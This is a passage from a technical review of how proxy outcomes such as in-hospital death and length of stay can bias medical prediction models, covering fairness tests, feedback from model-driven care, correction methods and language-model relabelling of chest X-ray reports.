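| SAPS II, an existing severity score | 3.8 points | 0.006 |
| MEWS, an existing early warning score | 7.4 points | below 0.001 |

They called the first two unbiased and the last two biased. A P value of 0.20 means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. The data also don't rule out a difference of about 4 points, which is roughly the gap for which they called SAPS II biased. Without any correction for race, the same model had a gap of 2.3 points with a P value of 0.07, so it would also have counted as unbiased by this standard.

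The correction rests on a strong assumption. The team divided the training patients by age and gave each one a weight, so that White and non-White patients of similar age appeared to die equally often. Suppose an age band contains 800 White patients, of whom 120 die, and 200 non-White patients, of whom 20 die. The method counts each non-White death 1.4 times and each White death 0.93 times, and it also adjusts the survivors' weights, which makes both death rates 14 percent. The correction is reasonable if the original difference came from how hospitals care for people or record their deaths. If the difference came from illness, the method removes real information about who is sick.

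The choice and grouping of patients also limit the result. The team excluded people with no recorded race, who died unusually often in another MIMIC-III cohort, and combined all non-White patients into one group, where gaps in opposite directions could cancel out. The paper defines its outcome as in-hospital death, but its table lists 32 percent of patients as deceased, compared with about 13 percent in the other cohort. The table may include people who died after discharge. If it does, and the model was trained on the same deaths, the model predicted a different outcome from the one the paper defines.

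Meng and colleagues instead calculated AUROC by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance for five models that predict in-hospital death from MIMIC-IV records. They found gaps of at most 0.08 and concluded that the models were generally fair. Gaps reached 0.11 among patients with blood cancers or cancer that had spread. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can't show whether the same score means the same risk in every group.

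The team also found that Black and Hispanic patients received mechanical ventilation and other breathing support less often than other patients, and for less time. They point out that illness or other factors could explain this. But if some of these patients needed more support than they got, their deaths partly reflect the care they received, and a model could predict death equally well in every group without revealing the problem. Ethnicity was also an input to the models, and the team's analysis ranked it among the important ones. The models could therefore have learned a separate relation between illness and death for each group, like the first model in the example with groups A and B.

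Tests on the proxy can also contradict each other. In that example, the model that knows the group catches 67 percent of recorded deaths in group A and 36 percent in group B, so it clearly fails the equal opportunity test. The model that doesn't know the group catches 56 and 54 percent and nearly passes. The calibration test gave the opposite results. Recorded deaths alone can't show which test to rely on, because that depends on why the death rates differ.

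A test on recorded deaths cannot detect deaths missing from the record. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups are dying, and hospitals send 10 from the first group and 25 from the second to hospice. Hospital records count these patients as survivors. A model flags 75 percent of the recorded deaths in both groups but only 40 percent of the hospice patients, because its training data labeled similar patients as survivors. The equal opportunity test shows no difference between the groups, although the model flags about 72 of the dying patients in the first and 66 in the second.

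These tests are still useful for a model that warns staff when a patient may die. If such a model misses many more deaths in one group, that group gets fewer warnings, whatever the reason for the deaths. Allen and colleagues had this use in mind, and MEWS's gap of 7.4 points would be worth investigating in any hospital that relies on the score. A model that passes is "unbiased" only in the sense that it misses similar shares of recorded deaths in each group, and patients with equal scores may still not be equally ill.

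### When predictions change care

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the outcomes it records afterwards are partly a result of the model. If the model flags a patient as likely to die and the treatment that follows prevents the death, the hospital records a survival. A new model trained on these records can then underestimate the risk to similar patients who don't get that treatment.

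Suppose the hospital in the first example gives extra care to everyone its model flags, and that this care prevents a third of their deaths. The model knows each patient's group, so it flags group A patients with $q$ of at least 0.5 and group B patients with $q$ of at least 0.75. The risk of death for a group B patient who certainly has the finding falls from 11 percent to 7.3 percent. A year later, the hospital trains a second model on the new records, without telling it who received extra care. No group B patients now have a risk of 9 percent or more, so the second model flags none of them. In group A it flags only patients with $q$ of at least 0.875. The patients it no longer flags lose the extra care that had lowered the recorded risk.

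Their deaths then rise again. If the hospital trains a third model on those records, it will flag the same patients as the first. The hospital would alternate between the two policies for as long as it kept retraining this way, and in every other round nobody in group B would get extra care.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts a high risk of death, more of the flagged patients will die, and the next model will assign a higher risk to similar patients. The Chicago plan could have done something similar with length of stay. If case managers had helped patients from wealthier ZIP codes leave sooner, the difference in length of stay between neighborhoods would have grown. ZIP code would then have become an even better predictor, and the next version of the model would have been more likely to direct help to the same places.

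Feedback also makes a model harder to check. Obermeyer's team compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health in the following year, when some of the highest-scoring patients were already getting extra help from a care program. If the program had made them much healthier, their health would have been a poor test of whether their scores were correct. The team ran several checks to rule out a large effect. The program enrolled only 1.3 percent of the sample, whereas a model that scored every chest X-ray in a hospital could influence the care of far more patients.

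## How can a biased proxy be detected and corrected?

Recorded outcomes alone can't show whether a proxy label is biased, so every remedy relies on something else, such as expert readings, a second proxy or an assumption about how the bias arose.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readings of a sample | Radiologists' time and many patients from every group | Too few cases when the finding is rare |
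| Comparing several proxies | At least one sound proxy | Proxies can share a fault |
| Comparing how learnable each label is | About 1,000 patients and several candidate labels | Real differences between groups can look like bias |
| Adjusting for error rates | The proxy's error rates in each group | Small mistakes in the rates become large ones |
| Leaving out inputs | A view of how each input relates to the finding | Developers can't delete what an image reveals |
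| Balanced or worst-group training | Only the recorded labels | It improves predictions of the label, right or wrong |
| Better labels from radiology reports | The text of the reports | Software can't recover what the radiologist missed |

### Reading a sample in every group

The most direct check is to have radiologists read some patients' X-rays, then count how often the outcome occurs separately among patients with and without the finding. If each rate is the same across patient groups, the proxy is unbiased in that sample, within the margin of error.

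Suppose a hospital wants to know how often patients with a collapsed lung die, expects a rate of about 15 percent, and wants a 95 percent margin of error of 5 percentage points. The number of patients it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

That is 196 patients with a collapsed lung in each group. The labels in MIMIC-CXR mark a collapsed lung in 4.0 percent of images from White patients and 1.8 percent of images from Black patients. If those rates also hold for patients, radiologists would have to read X-rays from 4,900 White and 10,900 Black patients to find that many. Zhang and colleagues had only about 6,800 images from Black patients in hospital, including repeat images of the same people.

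A margin of 5 points is also too wide to reveal most biases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 15 and 11 percent, as in groups A and B, a study needs about 1,100 patients with the finding in each group. At the same prevalences, identifying that many patients takes about 89,000 readings.

Hospitals can save many of those readings by choosing patients according to the outcome, which they already know for everyone. A random sample consists mostly of survivors with no collapsed lung. If 7 percent of patients die, reading X-rays from about 690 patients who died and 1,080 who survived gives roughly the same precision as 4,900 readings at random. Suppose that 8.6 percent of the first group and 3.7 percent of the second have a collapsed lung. The death rate among patients with a collapsed lung is then

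$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.086}{0.07 \times 0.086 + 0.93 \times 0.037} \approx 0.15$$

This design would still need more than 1,100 Black patients who died, because Black patients have a lower death rate and fewer collapsed lungs. The Boston data contain only about 300 images from such patients. Common findings are much easier to check. About 70 percent of the Boston images lack the "No Finding" label, so about 280 readings per group would include 196 abnormal X-rays.

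The checks researchers have done are smaller. Rafferty and Rajan report that two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from Stanford, with 20 images for each of six labels in each dataset. One radiologist agreed with 52 percent of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59 percent. For collapsed lung, one agreed with 6 of the 20 labels and the other with 8. Eight out of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 22 to 61 percent, and splitting the 20 images by sex or race would widen that range.

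The two radiologists also disagreed with each other about 24 of the 120 MIMIC-CXR labels, so expert readings contain errors too. If those errors are more common in one group, a sound proxy can look biased. At least two radiologists should read each image, without seeing the outcome or the original report.

### Comparing proxies that fail for different reasons

An easier check is to compare several outcomes, preferably with different weaknesses. Hospice transfers distort in-hospital death but not 30-day death, and the supply of nursing home places affects length of stay more than either measure of death. If a model is equally calibrated across groups on one proxy but not on another, one of the proxies may be biased, or one may be too weakly related to the finding to show a difference.

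The comparison can't show which proxy is biased, and a majority vote among proxies can be wrong. In the study of health costs, two of the three labels measured spending, so a vote would have favored the biased ones.

More proxies help only if their errors are unrelated. Three yes-or-no proxies produce eight combinations of answers, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers for each group. Each group also has seven unknowns, namely the prevalence of the finding and how often each of the three proxies is positive when the finding is present and when it is absent. In principle, a researcher could therefore work out all the error rates without expert readings.

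This works only if the proxies are independent among patients with the same finding status. Hospital outcomes are not, since a patient who dies on day 3 also has a short stay. Allowing for such links adds more unknowns than the data can determine. The researcher must therefore trust one of the proxies, as Mhasawade and colleagues require, or assume how the proxies' errors are related.

### Comparing how learnable the labels are

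*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called AEquity that needs no expert readings at first. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The more varied the patients, the more examples the network needs to reconstruct their data well. The team plots reconstruction error against the number of examples and uses the bend in the curve to estimate how many examples are enough. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 between two groups means one needs twice as many examples as the other.

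To test a label, the team uses it to sort patients into high and low risk, then compares the scores of Black and White patients within each category. If the label measures illness equally well in both groups, high-risk Black and White patients should have similar scores. With a label such as cost, the high-risk Black patients are sicker than the high-risk White patients.

The team tried this on the health cost data with 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. With total costs as the label, the scores of high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. The difference was also significant with avoidable costs as the label, but not with the number of chronic conditions (−0.04 to 0.16).

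This is encouraging, but researchers already knew which label was better. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, although the difference was smallest for chronic conditions.

The score measures how varied the patients are, not whether their labels are correct. Older people with pneumonia often have other illnesses, so they could be harder to learn about than younger people even if every label were correct. The check can also miss a bias. If a hospital failed to record a random third of the deaths in one group, the remaining deaths would come from the same mix of patients, and the score would barely change.

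Gulamali and colleagues also compared death within one year and within five years in a health survey of 47,261 Americans. The difference in scores between Black and White people was 1.00 for one year and 0.60 for five, so the team chose five-year death as the less biased label. Five-year death may be easier for a model to learn equally well in both groups, but it also reflects five years of income, housing and access to care. The smaller difference doesn't make it a better measure of how ill someone was at the start.

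A hospital could use AEquity to compare cutoffs for what counts as a long stay. Its developers didn't test it for label bias in chest X-rays because they had no better labels to check the results against. They also note that after the method finds a distorted label, producing a better one takes experts and money.

### Changing the label or adjusting the numbers

The simplest correction is to choose another outcome, such as death within 30 days or the number of days until a patient is medically ready to leave. A hospital with expert readings can calculate each group's rates with and without the finding for each candidate outcome and cutoff, then look for one where these rates differ little between groups. The outcome must also be much more common with the finding than without it. A cutoff of 60 days, for example, might give nearly equal rates in every group only because almost nobody stays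 that long.

A hospital that knows a proxy's error rates can instead keep the proxy and adjust for them. If $r$ is a group's outcome rate, and $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the rates with and without the finding, the prevalence of the finding is

$$\frac{r - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

In group B, 11 percent of patients with the finding die, as do 3 percent of those without it, for an overall death rate of 5.4 percent. The formula gives $(0.054 - 0.03)/(0.11 - 0.03) = 0.30$, the correct prevalence of the finding. Using group A's 15 percent death rate for patients with the finding would have given 0.20.

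The adjustment is very sensitive to errors in the rates. If the 11 percent came from 196 patients with the finding, its margin of error would be about 4.4 points, and the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 19 to 67 percent. To find those 196 patients, radiologists would have read about 650 X-rays, and those readings alone would give the prevalence to within 3.5 points. The proxy would add almost nothing to that estimate.

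Adjusting is more useful for a model's scores, because the hospital can apply it to patients whose X-rays no expert has read. The same predicted death risk would then become a higher chance of the finding in group B than in group A. The adjustment works only if the error rates are the same at every score and stay the same over time. Staff must also know each patient's group, but some records list race as unknown.

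Error rates from one hospital may not hold at another with different hospice use or discharge practices. They also describe only admitted patients, so extending them to people sent home requires a model of who gets admitted.

### Leaving out inputs that predict the proxy's errors

A hospital may be able to reduce bias without knowing the error rates, by leaving out inputs that mainly help a model predict the errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a formula for when this works. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $S$ the prediction of a simple model trained on the proxy, and $C$ the prediction of a model with extra inputs trained on the same proxy. Both models predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. With $X$ standing for the inputs they share, the formula is equivalent to

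$$E[(C-Y)^2] - E[(S-Y)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(C, Y \mid X)]$$

The left side is the extra error from using the larger model. The first term on the right is how much the extra inputs change the predictions for patients who are otherwise alike. The second is how closely those changes follow the true outcome. Extra inputs increase the error if they are unrelated to the true outcome, as in the example with groups A and B, or only weakly related to it. They help only if the true outcome changes by more than half as much as the prediction.

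Suppose a hospital wants to predict death within 30 days but trains on in-hospital death. Half of its patients live near a hospice, and the two halves are otherwise alike. In-hospital death rates are 6 percent for those near a hospice and 10 percent for the rest. A model with location as an input predicts these rates, and one without it predicts 8 percent for everyone. The table shows the average squared difference between the predictions and the true 30-day risk, in squared percentage points.

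| True 30-day risk near a hospice / elsewhere | Error with location | Error without location |
|---|---|---|
| 12% / 12% | 20 | 16 |
| 11% / 13% | 17 | 17 |
| 10% / 14% | 16 | 20 |

In the first row, location affects only where people die, so leaving it out helps. The second row is the break-even point, where the true risk differs between locations by half as much as the predictions do. In the last row, patients far from a hospice really are sicker, so leaving location out hurts.

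The paper tests the idea on simulated arrest data. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and a second also uses the neighborhood. The second model always predicts arrests better, but the first predicts actual offending better when the neighborhood has little effect on behavior.

The team then used records of 25,918 people arrested for a felony in a large US county. The data on rearrests were real, but nobody knows who committed further offenses, so the team simulated these under different assumptions. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, the model without location was better. If they were sufficiently more likely to offend again, the model with location was better. The arrest records can't show which assumption is right.

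Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, even if there are too few to train a model. A hospital could train two models on a proxy such as death, one with a suspect input and one without it, then use a few hundred expert readings to see which better identifies patients with the finding. This would be a good use of a sample too small to give precise error rates for each group. The method works for inputs a developer can delete, such as ZIP code, insurance or past length of stay, but not for what a model infers from an X-ray.

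### Why balanced training can't repair a wrong label

Another approach is to keep the label and change how the model learns. Pfohl and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on five tasks. Three used Stanford records, one each for predicting in-hospital death, a long stay and readmission. The other two predicted in-hospital death in the MIMIC-III and eICU intensive care data.

Ordinary training pools all patients and minimizes the average error. The team compared it with training a separate model for each group, training on equal numbers of patients from each group, and choosing the model with the best results in the worst-off group. They also tried worst-group training (distributionally robust optimization), which gives extra weight to whichever group has the worst results.

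Ordinary training left large gaps between patient groups at Stanford. The model for in-hospital death had an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Its AUROC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. The other methods rarely helped. Balancing the races in training reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from about 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. Worst-group training by age slightly improved calibration for the oldest patients but made predictions worse for younger ones. In the intensive care data, ordinary training did best overall and in every group.

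Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the groups where a model does poorly, or recording more useful information about those patients. Either step could reduce random error but would not correct a biased label.

All these methods evaluate predictions against the recorded outcome, so they couldn't improve the model that predicts deaths perfectly in groups A and B, even though it misses more than half of the cases in group B.

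Worst-group training can even focus on the wrong patients, because the standard training error tends to be higher where an outcome is more common. A model that predicted only the death rate of each Stanford age group would have an average error of about 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90 and 0.04 for those aged 30 to 45, though it could not distinguish patients within either group. The team tested a version that corrects for this, but no correction of this kind can show whether recorded deaths fairly measure illness. If doctors withdraw treatment more often in one group, the method may give that group more weight and train the model to predict withdrawals better.

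A smaller gap between groups doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Gulamali and colleagues also used their score to decide which patients' X-rays to add to a training set. For consolidation, this narrowed the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, but AUROC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

### Using language models to repair diagnostic labels

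Researchers can try to improve the diagnostic labels instead of correcting an outcome proxy. Language models can read radiology reports more flexibly than the phrase-matching software behind the MIMIC-CXR labels. *ChexFract* (2025) reports that this software misses many fractures that radiologists clearly mention, so the 1.7 percent of images with a fracture label is probably too low. For that study, the MIMIC-CXR test set was relabeled with GPT-4o.

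Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, tested a small language model on 687 reports that radiologists had labeled. Its average F1 score was 0.901, higher than the CheXpert labeller's 0.886 but slightly lower than the 0.905 of CheXbert, which Smit and colleagues introduced in 2020.

In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that also quotes the sentence supporting each label, so that people can check the label. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for findings the report describes as present.

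| Reports | CheXpert labeller | CheXbert | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 from Boston | 83.6 | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| 350 from Boston, with a different list of findings | 70.9 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| 200 from the US National Institutes of Health | 78.6 | 82.6 | 84.6 |

The new model did better than the CheXpert labeller on all three sets, but it beat CheXbert by a statistically significant margin only on the last. When the team scored whether the model gave both the right status and a relevant quotation on the reports from the National Institutes of Health, the F1 score was 82.6 percent for findings that were present and only 18.2 percent for uncertain ones. The low score on uncertain findings matters for pneumonia, which MIMIC-CXR labels as uncertain more often than as present.

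Tests across hospitals show a similar pattern. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions ran the same model and prompt on their own reports. Klenske writes in the bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that one site compared eight models and reached about 95 percent accuracy. Pneumonia was harder because radiologists often describe it ambiguously.

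High average accuracy can hide differences between groups. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four labelling tools with radiologists' readings of 692 MIMIC reports, balanced by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

GPT-4 got 91.6 percent of labels right and the CheXpert labeller got 90.2 percent, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same reports. Error rates differed by age for GPT-4 and two of the other tools. The CheXpert labeller's error rate was highest for patients over 80, while GPT-4's was highest, at 8.3 percent, for those aged 60 to 80. A labeller that is more accurate overall can therefore still be less accurate for some age groups than for others.

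Better labels may still narrow fairness gaps in the models trained on them. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained models on 243,331 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, once with the CheXpert labels and once with labels from a language model. With the new labels, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients fell from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points for a conventional model. Gaps between the youngest and oldest patients fell by 35 to 46 percent. If the team also evaluated the models against the new labels, part of the improvement comes from the change in test labels rather than from fairer models.

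Lotfinia and colleagues found that differences in hospital, X-ray view and age don't explain racial gaps in false positive rates. When they compared patients who were alike in all three, 88 of their 117 models still had a significant gap.

### When the radiologist's report is wrong

Better reading of reports corrects some kinds of error much more than others. Rafferty and Rajan looked up the reports for 71 MIMIC-CXR images where at least one of their radiologists had rejected the label. In 61 cases, the report supported the radiologist, so the labelling software had probably misread the report. A good language model could fix many of these labels.

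But their sample contained only images that already had one of the six labels, so it mostly reveals findings that the software wrongly added. It reveals little about findings the radiologist never wrote down, which were common in the Cambridge study by Fytas and colleagues.

Even software that never misreads a report can't close the gap in labeling between two groups if reports omit more findings in one of them. Suppose reports mention 90 percent of collapsed lungs in one group and 60 percent in the other, and the old software catches 85 percent of the mentions in both. It labels about 77 percent of the cases in the first group and 51 percent in the second. Error-free software would label 90 and 60 percent, which would improve the labels in both groups but widen the gap from about 26 to 30 percentage points.

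A possible next step is to ask a language model to find mistakes in the reports. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that both models failed at this without worked examples. Newer models may do better, especially on reports that contradict themselves. But a report that leaves out a small collapsed lung can read like a normal one, so finding that error requires looking at the image again.

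Hospital outcomes can help choose which images to reread. A patient with a "No Finding" label who died within days is a better candidate for a second reading than one who went home the same afternoon. The hospital should also reread a random sample of the survivors' images. Otherwise, it would find and correct more mistakes in groups with more recorded deaths, and the corrections would introduce a new bias.

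### What a paper should report

Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 11 questions about bias in predictive models. Two apply directly to proxies, namely whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate stand-in for patients' health or needs and whether it was measured in the same way across groups and settings. They applied the checklist to four widely used readmission models and found that none of the external validation studies had compared results for Black and White patients.

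For a hospital outcome, readers can't answer those two questions without the following facts:

- **The exact definition.** A paper should state whether deaths in a hospice or after discharge count. For length of stay, it should give the cutoff, the starting point, and the label for a patient who dies early.
- **Who has no outcome.** This includes people sent home from the emergency department and anyone the researchers excluded.
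- **The counts in each group.** Readers need the numbers of patients, images and positive outcomes, with unknown race as its own category.
- **The base rates.** These should be crude and age-adjusted, and a length-of-stay label needs them at more than one cutoff.
- **The link to the finding.** The paper should give the outcome's rate with and without the finding in each group, along with the number of expert readings behind it. If nobody has measured these rates, it should say so and explain why the authors believe that the proxy is unbiased.
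- **The size of any gap.** Curves alone aren't enough. The paper should give the gaps as numbers, with margins of error that come from resampling patients rather than images, and repeat the analysis with a second proxy that has different weaknesses.
- **The use of the score.** The paper should say what a high score leads to, because that decides which group a bias harms.
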